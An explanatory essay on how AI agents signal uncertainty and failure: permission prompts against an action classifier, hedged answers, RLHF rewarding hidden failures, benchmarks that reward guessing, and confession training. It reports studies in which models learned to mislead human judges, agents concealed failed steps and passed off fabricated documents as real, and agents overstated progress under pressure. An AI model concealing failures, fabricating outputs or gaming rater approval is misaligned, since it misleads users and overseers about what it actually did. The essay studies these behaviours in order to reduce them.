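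The number of alerts that clinicians follow can overstate the alerts' effect, because a doctor might have changed the dose anyway. Wiczorek and colleagues cite Vashitz and colleagues (2009), who studied reminders to physicians and recommended comparing how people respond to a signal with what they do without one. The same comparison would be useful for permission prompts, because a programmer who rejects a bad command might otherwise have noticed it when she reviewed the code.

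### The test with planted commands

Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor to measure how often people approve dangerous commands. The testers knew only that they were taking part in a coding study. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. The vendor recorded whether the tester approved it, but the dangerous command did not run even if they did.

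Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused. Auto mode, in which an AI classifier reviews each action, blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. Anthropic also reported how often the two disagreed, which is enough to work out the rest:

| | Testers refused | Testers approved |
|---|---|---|
| **Classifier blocked the command** | 137 | 800 |
| **Classifier allowed the command** | 6 | 110 |

In this test, adding human review to the classifier would have caught very few extra commands. The two together would have caught 943 commands, or 89.6%, compared with 89.0% for the classifier alone. The testers caught only 5% of the commands that the classifier missed.

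Testers also did worse in longer sessions. They stopped about 17% of the dangerous commands early on but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's rate stayed flat. Asking too often therefore removes much of the benefit of asking. Under the interruption rule, with the same 100-minute loss and half-minute interruption, a prompt early in a session is worthwhile if the chance of danger is above about 3%, but after 50 prompts the chance has to be above 10%.

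The fall from 17% to 5% looks like habituation, but learning could also explain it. A tester who has seen 50 harmless prompts has good reason to expect the next one to be harmless. Differences between testers may also have contributed. Those who click quickly get through more prompts, so the people who reached 50 may have been less careful from the start. Anthropic did not say whether it randomized when the dangerous command appeared, which would help rule this out.

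Testers were not protecting their own code, so they may have cared less than a programmer whose work was at risk. But they knew that someone was evaluating them, which usually makes people more careful. The rate among real users could therefore be higher or lower than 13.6%.

Anthropic used the result to justify its new default but did not report how often the classifier blocks safe commands. A classifier that blocked every command would have caught all 1,053 dangerous ones but been useless. The closest figure to a false alarm rate comes from the software company Gusto, where about 10% of sessions included a block, but that figure doesn't separate correct blocks from mistaken ones.

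False alarms burden users less in auto mode than they would with ordinary warnings. Claude usually looks for another route after a block, so a mistaken block mostly makes the software do extra work, and Anthropic can use a more cautious classifier. Misses are harder for users to deal with because a dangerous action that the classifier allows goes ahead without a prompt.

### Hedged answers

A hedge is also a warning, but it is part of the answer, so the reader doesn't have to stop and click anything. Small changes in its wording can greatly affect how often people rely on the answer. *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) found that people relied on 4% of answers that began "I'm not sure, maybe it's" and 88% of those that began "I'm sure it's". They relied on 52% of answers that began "I'm pretty sure it's", compared with 68% for "I would answer it's". People may take "pretty sure" as an admission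 of doubt.

These differences show that people respond to hedges, but a hedge helps only if it makes people doubt wrong answers. *I'm Not Sure, But* (Kim, Liao and colleagues, 2024) tested whether hedges improve people's decisions. In the study, 404 people answered eight difficult yes-or-no medical questions and could search the internet. Most participants also saw an AI search engine's answers, which were based on real answers from Microsoft's Copilot in 2023. Four of the eight AI answers were wrong. For some participants, half of the AI answers, chosen at random, began with a hedge.

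| What people saw | Correct final answers |
|---|---|
| AI answers without hedges | 63.9% |
| Half with an impersonal hedge, such as "It's not clear, but it seems like" | 67.9% |
| Half with a first-person hedge, such as "I'm not sure, but it seems like" | 72.8% |
| No AI | 74.2% |

First-person hedges raised accuracy significantly, while the smaller gain from impersonal ones could have been due to chance. *Referential Uncertainty in Human-AI Collaboration* (Poelitz, Doshi-Velez and Lindley, 2026) says that the hedges in this study reduced acceptance without improving accuracy, but Kim and colleagues reported that accuracy did improve.

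Random hedges helped even though they did not indicate which answers were wrong, because the AI was wrong half of the time and almost any extra caution was useful. People who saw a first-person hedge were more likely to say that they had searched the internet. The hedges also seem to have made people warier of answers without one. When the AI was wrong and did not hedge, 43.6% of people in the first-person group still answered correctly, compared with 33.0% of people who never saw a hedge.

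Within the first-person group, a hedge raised users' accuracy by 8.4 percentage points when the AI was wrong and lowered it by 3.0 points when the AI was right. If those effects stayed the same with a better AI, random hedges would reduce accuracy once the AI was wrong less than about 26% of the time. The estimates are rough, but they suggest that hedging every answer is a poor policy for current models, which make far fewer mistakes than a 2023 search engine did on these questions. The hedges also made people less willing to use the system, so companies have a commercial reason to avoid them.

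#### Hedges on the right answers

Poelitz and colleagues studied what happens when hedges do point to errors. They used recordings of a puzzle game in which a person describes a piece and GPT-4.1 picks it out and places it. The person can't see the AI's pieces, so a phrase like "the pink piece" may fit several. The AI often repeated the person's description without indicating which piece it had chosen.

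The researchers showed the recordings to 210 people and asked what they would do after each move. Only about 36% of the moves were right. One group saw the AI's original message, and a second saw a version with a precise description of the piece. Two more groups saw that description with hedges added. For one of them, the researchers used the known answers to hedge about half of the wrong moves and none of the right ones. For the other, the hedges depended on the AI's own uncertainty. A fifth group saw the original message and the board itself.

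The last column below is an estimate of how often people accepted a right move or questioned a wrong one, calculated from the two acceptance rates and the 36% share of right moves.

| What people saw | Accepted right moves | Accepted wrong moves | Good decisions (approximate) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original message | 79% | 78% | 42% |
| Precise description | 79% | 57% | 56% |
| Description and accurately placed hedges | 74% | 36% | 67% |
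| Description and hedges from the AI's own uncertainty | 60% | 50% | 54% |
| Original message and the board | 65% | 30% | 68% |

With the original messages, people couldn't tell right moves from wrong ones. Accurately placed hedges helped them about as much as seeing the board did. No real product could place hedges this way, because a product that could identify its wrong answers could correct them instead. The result shows how much a perfectly accurate signal could help, even if it covered only half of the errors.

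The finding about precise descriptions is the more practical one. They lowered acceptance of wrong moves by 21 percentage points without changing acceptance of right ones, and they didn't require the AI to detect that it might be wrong. A person who asked for a pink spiral and read that the AI had placed a blue one could see the mistake. Similarly, if the retail manager's agent names the shops included in its total, she may notice that one is missing even if the agent hasn't detected the omission.

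Adding hedges based on the AI's own uncertainty was, if anything, worse than using the description alone. These hedges appeared on 29 wrong moves and 13 right ones, so 69% of them were on wrong moves. Hedges placed at random would have done nearly as well, because about 64% of all the moves were wrong. Acceptance fell most on the 13 right moves, from 87% to 49%. On the 29 wrong moves, it fell from 57% to 41%, a drop that could have been due to chance.

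The AI's uncertainty was a poor guide to its mistakes because it responded to only one of their main causes. Poelitz and colleagues measured uncertainty by asking the model how likely each piece was to be the right one. When instructions were vague, the model appropriately spread its estimates over more pieces. When the researchers added similar-looking pieces to the board, errors rose from 19% to 50%, but the model's uncertainty hardly changed. It often chose a lookalike, with almost as much confidence as it had in the right piece. A hedge based on this measure would therefore not appear on many of the mistakes that are hardest for a person to spot.

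The AI could also have asked which piece the person meant. In tests on the same instructions, GPT-4.1 asked for clarification on 3.5% of turns, GPT-5.5 on 6.2% and GPT-5 on 16.7%. GPT-5's questions were better targeted than the hedges. It questioned 22% of the instructions that had led to a wrong move in the original game and 11% of those that had led to a right one. But a question stops the work, so even a well-targeted one needs more justification than a note.

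People in this study judged recordings with nothing at stake, so they may have accepted moves more casually than they would in their own games. The game also used a fairly old model whose moves were mostly wrong. A newer model would probably make fewer errors, but its hedges would need to be more accurate to keep the same positive predictive value, as with the detector at the start of this section.

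### Signals that adapt to the user and the task

If the right amount of warning depends on the stakes, the agent's reliability and the person's attention, a fixed setting will often be wrong. Google Labs puts the interruption rule into words, arguing that an agent should decide explicitly when to stay silent because interrupting a developer who is concentrating has a real downside.

In March 2026, Amazon Science's *Designing AI agents that know when to step back* described a prototype that tries to adjust automatically how much it explains and how often it asks for approval. A second agent monitors how complex and risky the task seems and how comfortable the user is. If the user is a beginner or the work involves sensitive data, the system explains more and asks more often. It goes back to normal when confidence recovers or the task ends, and the user can override the changes.

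Early testers disagreed about how much they wanted to see. Some found the most verbose setting exhausting, while others liked the guidance. One wanted to review the agent's plan beforehand but found the high setting "too annoying because I had to approve everything."

Several testers didn't notice that the system was adapting until someone told them. Amazon Science takes this as a sign that the adjustment was seamless. Seamless adjustment is fine for explanations nobody needs, but risky for warnings. If the retail manager doesn't know her agent has stopped reporting small gaps, she will take a report without notes to mean there were no gaps. The cockpit rule described earlier deals with a similar problem by requiring the flight deck to show when the crew have silenced an alert. An adaptive agent could likewise display its current setting, for example "Reporting gaps above $10,000 only."

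A user's comfort is also a doubtful guide to how much she needs to see. Some participants in Zhou and colleagues' study wanted few checks on shopping because it seemed trivial, although agents often got it wrong. Users can be comfortable because an agent has a good record or because nobody noticed its errors.

An agent that learns from its own record can fall into the same trap. Zhou and colleagues suggest updating the estimated accuracy of each step as successes and failures come in, which would reduce the number of checks as the agent improves. This works if someone notices the failures. Suppose an agent gets 90% of its steps right and starts with a correct estimate of 90%, to which it gives as much weight as to ten observed steps. Over the next 100 steps it makes 10 errors, but the user catches only 13.6% of them, and the agent counts the rest as successes. Its estimate rises to about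 98%:

(9 + 98.6) / (10 + 100) ≈ 98%

The agent now estimates the chance of an error at about 2%. That is below the 3.7% threshold for a 100-minute loss and a half-minute interruption, so it stops asking for approval, even though the real chance is still 10% and it should keep asking. Random spot checks, like those suggested earlier for the retail manager, would prevent this. If the agent updated its estimate only from 30 such checks that caught 80% of the errors, it would put the chance of an error at about 8% on average and keep asking.

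## Whether training on user approval teaches AI to hide failures

An agent that counts unnoticed errors as successes overrates itself. Training can go wrong in a similar way because companies train models partly on people's ratings, and raters can mark down only the failures they notice.

A popular method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which has three steps:

1. People compare two answers to the same request and choose the better one.
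2. The company trains a second model, the reward model, to predict those choices by giving each answer a score.
3. The company trains the chatbot to produce answers that score highly.

Suppose raters compare two replies to the retail manager's request for last month's sales:

- "The twelve shops took $477,000."
- "Eleven shops took $437,000. I couldn't open the file for the twelfth."

The first reply includes an invented figure, but the raters can't see the files. That reply looks more complete, and 60% of the raters choose it. A standard reward model reproduces this split by scoring the first reply higher by ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41.

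In a common version of the third step, training multiplies the odds of the first reply by e^(0.41/*β*), where *β* limits how far the chatbot can move from its original behavior. If the chatbot gave the two replies equally often before training and *β* is 0.1, the odds become 1.5¹⁰, or about 58 to 1. The chatbot then invents the figure 98% of the time, although four in ten raters preferred the honest reply.

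The same arithmetic would help the manager if the raters could see that the twelfth file had failed to open. If 60% of them then chose the second reply, the chatbot would admit the gap 98% of the time. So RLHF can teach a chatbot either to admit failures or to hide them, depending on what raters know and value. But even well-informed raters judge an answer when they read it, and may approve one they would later regret approving.

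### What raters and reward models mark down

Raters seem to dislike doubt more than they like confidence. *Relying on the Unreliable* examined existing datasets of human choices between answers and found no special preference for confident phrases such as "I'm sure". But hedges, or expressions of uncertainty, appeared in 5.02% of the answers that raters rejected and 4.47% of those they chose. In direct comparisons, raters preferred hedged answers 9% less often than answers without hedges.

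The difference is small, and the hedged answers may have been worse in other ways, since people and models tend to hedge when they don't know the answer. But as the sales example shows, training can turn a slight preference into a strong habit. The same paper found that models trained with RLHF used more confident phrases than hedges, while models without that training did the opposite.

In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested the effect of hedging separately from answer quality by giving five reward models the same answers with and without the opening "I'm not entirely sure, but I think the answer is". A good reward model should score a plain right answer highest, then a hedged right answer, then a hedged wrong answer, and a plain wrong answer lowest.

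All five reward models generally scored unhedged wrong answers above hedged wrong ones, when they should have done the opposite. They also identified the right answer less often when it was hedged, with accuracy falling by 22.6% on average. One of the five led a public ranking of reward models at the time, so the problem was not limited to old or weak systems.

Fein and colleagues then reduced the bias without retraining. They found and removed a pattern in each reward model's internal activity that distinguished hedged answers from direct ones. Afterwards, each model tended to favor direct answers on questions where it could already tell right answers from wrong ones, and hedged answers on questions where it couldn't.

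Their results on length suggest some caution about such repairs. Developers had trained newer reward models not to favor long answers, and several now penalized length so heavily that they sometimes scored a short wrong answer above a long correct one. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) argues that correcting one bias can redirect training pressure elsewhere. A developer who simply rewarded hedges could end up with a chatbot that hedged everything, which would be no more informative than never hedging.

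The harm from missing hedges depends on what users do with confident answers. In a study across several languages, Rathi and colleagues asked three models to answer multiple-choice questions and express some degree of certainty in each answer. Separately, they asked bilingual people whether they would rely on an AI's answer to a hard geography question or look it up. People saw only the start of each answer, such as "I think it's…", so they had to judge by the wording.

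| | English | French | German | Japanese |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o's strongly worded answers that were wrong | 11% | 16% | 15% | 15% |
| Strongly worded answers that people relied on | 66% | 55% | 62% | 79% |
| Estimated chance of relying on a wrong one | 7% | 9% | 10% | 12% |

The last row is the product of the first two, which assumes that people rely on right and wrong answers equally often. GPT-4o hedged much more in Japanese than in English, but Japanese speakers were also more willing to rely on hedged answers, which reduced the protection the hedges gave them. A company can't fix the problem by translating its English hedges.

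The models in this study are now old, and the newest ones would probably make fewer errors. The study also measured reliance, not approval, so it can't show that users reward confident wording. But it adds to the evidence that a chatbot can mislead users without claiming to be certain. The researchers note that models rarely express how certain they are unless asked, and that people rely on plain answers even more than on emphatic ones. Training that only removes hedges would therefore be enough to leave users with no sign of a failure.

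### Wrong answers that became more convincing

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested how training on ratings changes a model's behavior. They trained small language models to answer questions about long passages and to write programs, then paid people to judge the models' output from before and after training. The judges had three minutes for each question and ten for each program, and earned more when they judged correctly.

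For the questions, the researchers used two reward models, one trained on careful judgments of similar answers and the other on the choices of visitors to Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare chatbots.

| | Questions, careful judgments | Questions, Chatbot Arena | Programs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rise in answers that people approved | 6 points | 9 points | 14 points |
| Wrong answers approved before training | 41% | 47% | 30% |
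| Wrong answers approved after training | 65% | 70% | 48% |

The models hardly became more accurate, so most of the extra approval was undeserved. After training, the question-answering models defended wrong choices with more consistent arguments and more believable invented evidence. The programming model wrote faulty programs that were harder to read but passed the simple tests people ran. Carelessness doesn't explain the result, because people spent slightly longer checking these programs than the ones written before training (558 seconds versus 540).

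Wen and colleagues also trained models to answer correctly rather than to win approval. Those models became more accurate, and their wrong answers misled people far less often. The training method was otherwise much the same, so this is the study's best evidence that the flawed reward caused the problem.

The programming result is weaker evidence about human approval than the paper's title suggests. The researchers had too few human judgments of programs to train a reward model, so they rewarded any program that passed the two easiest tests. That reward agreed with people's judgments almost as well as people agreed with each other, but no human raters took part in the training. The models were also very small by current standards. A stronger model has fewer failures to hide on such tasks, but could hide them better.

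RLHF can also make models more honest. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) notes that it has reduced some falsehoods, including conspiracy theories and common misconceptions. Raters can recognize many of these, so marking them down works. RLHF is least reliable for errors that raters can't spot, such as an invented figure for the twelfth shop.

### Tests that give no credit for "I don't know"

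Models would make things up even if no one rated their answers. Developers first train a model to predict text, and some facts appear too rarely in that text for the model to learn them. Kalai and colleagues prove that, under certain assumptions, if 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear only once, the model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong at this stage. They then ask why later training doesn't teach models to admit when they don't know.

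*Why Language Models Hallucinate* argues that models keep hallucinating because developers judge them by tests that reward guessing. Of ten popular tests it examined, nine gave no credit for "I don't know." The tenth gave partial credit, but might still score "I don't know" below a passable answer that contained a falsehood. When wrong answers carry no penalty, a model, like a student, scores best by never leaving a blank.

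Suppose a model is 60% sure of an answer. If a right answer earns one point and anything else earns zero, guessing is worth 0.6 points on average and declining is worth nothing. If a wrong answer costs three points, guessing is worth:

0.6 × 1 − 0.4 × 3 = −0.6

The model should now decline. In general, when a wrong answer costs *L* points, guessing pays only if the chance of being right is above *L*/(1 + *L*):

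| Cost of a wrong answer | Guess only if more than |
|---|---|
| 0 points | 0% sure |
| 1 point | 50% sure |
| 3 points | 75% sure |
| 9 points | 90% sure |

OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025), a summary of the paper for a wider audience, compares two of the company's models on SimpleQA, a test of hard factual questions:

| | Right | Wrong | Declined | Score if errors cost 1 point |
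|---|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 24% | 75% | 1% | −51 |
| GPT-5-thinking-mini | 22% | 26% | 52% | −4 |

The o4-mini model is slightly more accurate than GPT-5-thinking-mini but gives nearly three times as many wrong answers. GPT-5-thinking-mini scores higher if the penalty for a wrong answer is more than about 0.04 points. Few users would choose a smaller penalty, so ranking by accuracy alone favors the wrong model for almost everyone.

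In *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (*Nature*, April 2026), a team led by Kalai used an experiment to show how this discourages developers from fixing the problem. The researchers added a simple check to four leading models. Each model answered a SimpleQA question twice, judged whether its two answers agreed, and declined to answer if they didn't. The percentages of wrong answers below are calculated from the paper's scores with and without a one-point penalty.

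| | Right, without check | Right, with check | Wrong, without check | Wrong, with check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71% | 61% | 28% | 9% |
| GPT-5 | 49% | 42% | 44% | 14% |
| Grok 4 | 49% | 36% | 47% | 15% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37% | 34% | 30% | 20% |

The check removed two to four wrong answers for every right one. But all four models would have fallen in an accuracy ranking, so a developer who cared about that ranking would leave the check out.

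The researchers propose stating the penalty in the question, as some human exams do. When they did this, the models declined more often as the penalty rose, and the check improved every model's average score. But the models were still not well calibrated. When the penalty was three or nine points per error, all four scored below zero without the check, so they would have done better by declining every question.

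Developers can also build the penalty into training. *Honesty over Accuracy* (2025) describes a reward of 1 for a right answer, 0 for "I don't know" and a penalty for a wrong answer. Developers could set the penalty at 1 for homework help and at 100 for medical diagnosis, where a model should then answer only when it is more than 99% sure. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) reports that moderate rewards for declining significantly reduced wrong answers without severely harming performance, particularly in larger models.

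Those methods need questions with known answers, such as mathematics problems. They would be harder to use for a business report, where someone would first have to find out what the twelfth shop really took in.

### Whether users would leave a more cautious chatbot

Companies have a commercial reason to hesitate before training chatbots to disclose failures. Users notice every refusal but miss many errors, so they may leave a chatbot that says when it can't answer for one that presents guesses as fact.

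The SimpleQA results show how strong this effect could be. Suppose users notice 12% of wrong answers, as in the retail manager's example. In 100 questions, GPT-5-thinking-mini would disappoint them about 55 times, with 52 refusals and three noticed errors. The much less reliable o4-mini would disappoint them only ten times. Users would be equally annoyed by the two models only if a noticed error bothered them about nine times as much as a refusal.

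That could happen if the error had serious consequences, but probably not if it was a wrong answer in a pub quiz. SimpleQA is also deliberately hard, so a chatbot would have to decline far fewer everyday questions. An AI can also be honest without declining, and the agent that reports eleven shops and names the missing one has still done most of the job.

Evidence about what users would tolerate is mixed. In the medical experiment described in the previous section, hedges made people less willing to use the system. By contrast, *MetaFaith* (Liu, Yona and colleagues, 2025) found that people preferred answers with more honest wording in 83% of comparisons. The method is to instruct a model to reflect on how sure it is and word its answer accordingly.

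Liu and colleagues measured this kind of honesty by comparing how decisive each statement sounded with how consistently the model repeated it. If a model states a sales total without hedging but gives the same total in only 12 of 20 further attempts, its wording is too confident. The instructions improved the match between models' wording and their consistency by up to 61%, without new training.

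The 83% is harder to interpret. Liu and colleagues describe the competing answers once as the models' original answers and once as answers that followed a simple request to express uncertainty. If the second description is right, people were choosing between two kinds of hedged answer, and the result shows only that they prefer good hedges to clumsy ones. They also weren't choosing a product to use every day. A company could settle the question by giving some users a more cautious version for several months and counting how many stayed.

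### How much current models guess

Leading models differ so much in how often they guess that guessing can't be an unavoidable result of the technology. Artificial Analysis, a firm that compares AI models, measures this with a set of factual questions called AA-Omniscience. Its "hallucination rate" is the percentage of wrong answers among the questions a model either got wrong or declined to answer.

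| Model | Reported | Guessed when it could not answer correctly |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra (OpenAI) | November 2026 | 59% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 (Anthropic) | October 2026 | 50% |
| Gemini 4 Argon (Google) | October 2026 | 4% |

If each of these models could answer half of the questions correctly, Astra would give about 30 wrong answers in 100 questions, Opus 25 and Argon two. In practice their accuracy differs, and a high rate matters less for a model that rarely lacks the answer. The website Live in the Future reports that an earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.5, had the highest accuracy recorded on this test, 57%, when it came out in April 2026, but guessed on nearly nine in ten of the remaining questions, which means almost 40 wrong answers in 100. Argon's result makes it hard to believe the site's claim that this guessing is structurally inevitable.

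Google also seems to have changed its approach quickly. In the *Nature* experiment, Gemini 3 Pro guessed on nearly all the SimpleQA questions it could not answer correctly. The two tests aren't strictly comparable, but the choice of questions alone can't explain a difference between nearly 100% and 4%.

Accuracy tests also encourage guessing, so these rates can't show how much of it comes from training on user approval. They do show that models fall short of what their developers ask for. OpenAI says its Model Spec considers it "better to indicate uncertainty or ask for clarification" than to give confident information that may be wrong, and Anthropic's constitution calls for similar openness. Yet both companies' models guessed at least half the time when they didn't have the right answer.

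### Agents that conceal failed steps

An agent can hide a failed action as well as a gap in its knowledge. In *Are Your Agents Upward Deceivers?*, Guo, Liu and colleagues (2025) tested agents based on 11 models on 200 tasks that they could not complete as instructed. The title refers to employees who hide bad news from their bosses. The instructions were ordinary requests that never encouraged the agents to lie.

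| What went wrong | What the agent did | Average share of cases |
|---|---|---|
| The file would not open | Did not report it | 63% |
| The file lacked the necessary information | Answered without saying so | 76% |
| The file would not open, but one with a similar name would | Used the other file without saying so | 54% |
| The agent had no tool for downloading a document | Did not report the failed download | 72% |
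| The document to download did not exist | Did not report it | 61% |

The first row is nearly identical to the retail manager's problem. In the last two situations, some agents went further and wrote a false document, saved it under the requested name and passed it off as the real one. They did this in 22% of cases when they lacked the tool and in 45% when the document did not exist. The researchers counted an agent as honest if it gave any hint that the document was made up.

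Guo and colleagues call this deception, which they define as a final report that suggests more success than the agent achieved, whether or not the agent intended to mislead. In many cases, the agent recorded the failure, with entries such as "No results found!", just before giving the user a confident answer that didn't mention it.

Part of the problem was that many tasks required an answer in a fixed format, such as one choice from a list. When the researchers removed this requirement for three of the worst models, the share of failures that each left unreported fell from 88% to 48%, from 95% to 73% and from 88% to 53%. If the manager's software accepts only a number, the agent has nowhere to mention the missing shop. A company could fix that without any training by adding a field for problems.

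Adding a few lines that told the agents not to guess and to report anything unusual also helped. The same three models still concealed failures in 25% to 50% of cases, down from 64% to 83%.

Guo and colleagues suggest that training teaches models to give answers that look helpful and complete, and that agents treat error messages as minor setbacks. They did not vary the training, so this explanation is plausible but untested. Differences between models suggest that training matters. GPT-5, which OpenAI had specifically trained to be less deceptive, never hid the fact that a document did not exist. But that honesty didn't carry over to the similar-looking case of an unreadable file, which GPT-5 failed to report 63% of the time, compared with 28% for the older GPT-4.1.

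*DecepEval* (2026) tested the effect of incentives by comparing agents under neutral instructions with agents under pressure to report success. The pressure increased deception in all three kinds of task. In one case, the instructions said the agent would lose marks for admitting that it had not changed the code. The agent understood the fault in the program but overstated how much it had finished. This pressure came from instructions rather than training, but it resembles the pressure from a rater who marks down every admission of failure.

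### Rewarding a separate confession

If a model can lose reward for answering honestly, one solution is to reward honesty separately. OpenAI researchers tried this in *Training LLMs for Honesty via Confessions* (2025). After the model answered, they asked it to report whether it had followed its instructions and where it had fallen short. The reward for this confession depended only on its honesty and did not affect the reward for the answer.

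In the sales example, the agent might still earn a high score for reporting $477,000. But it would then earn more by confessing that it made up the twelfth figure than by hiding this, and confessing would not lower its score for the original answer. The method relies on the truth being easier to produce than a second convincing lie.

The researchers trained a version of GPT-5 to confess and tested it on tasks unlike those in its training. When its main answer was dishonest or left out a shortcoming, it often admitted this in the confession, and training made the confessions modestly more honest.

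A confession can't reveal a mistake that the model hasn't detected. If the twelfth file had opened with half its rows missing, the agent might have missed the problem and reported that all had gone well. A confession also doesn't correct the misleading answer. Developers could use confessions to find failures during testing, but a confession would help the manager only if the product showed it to her before she sent the total to the board.
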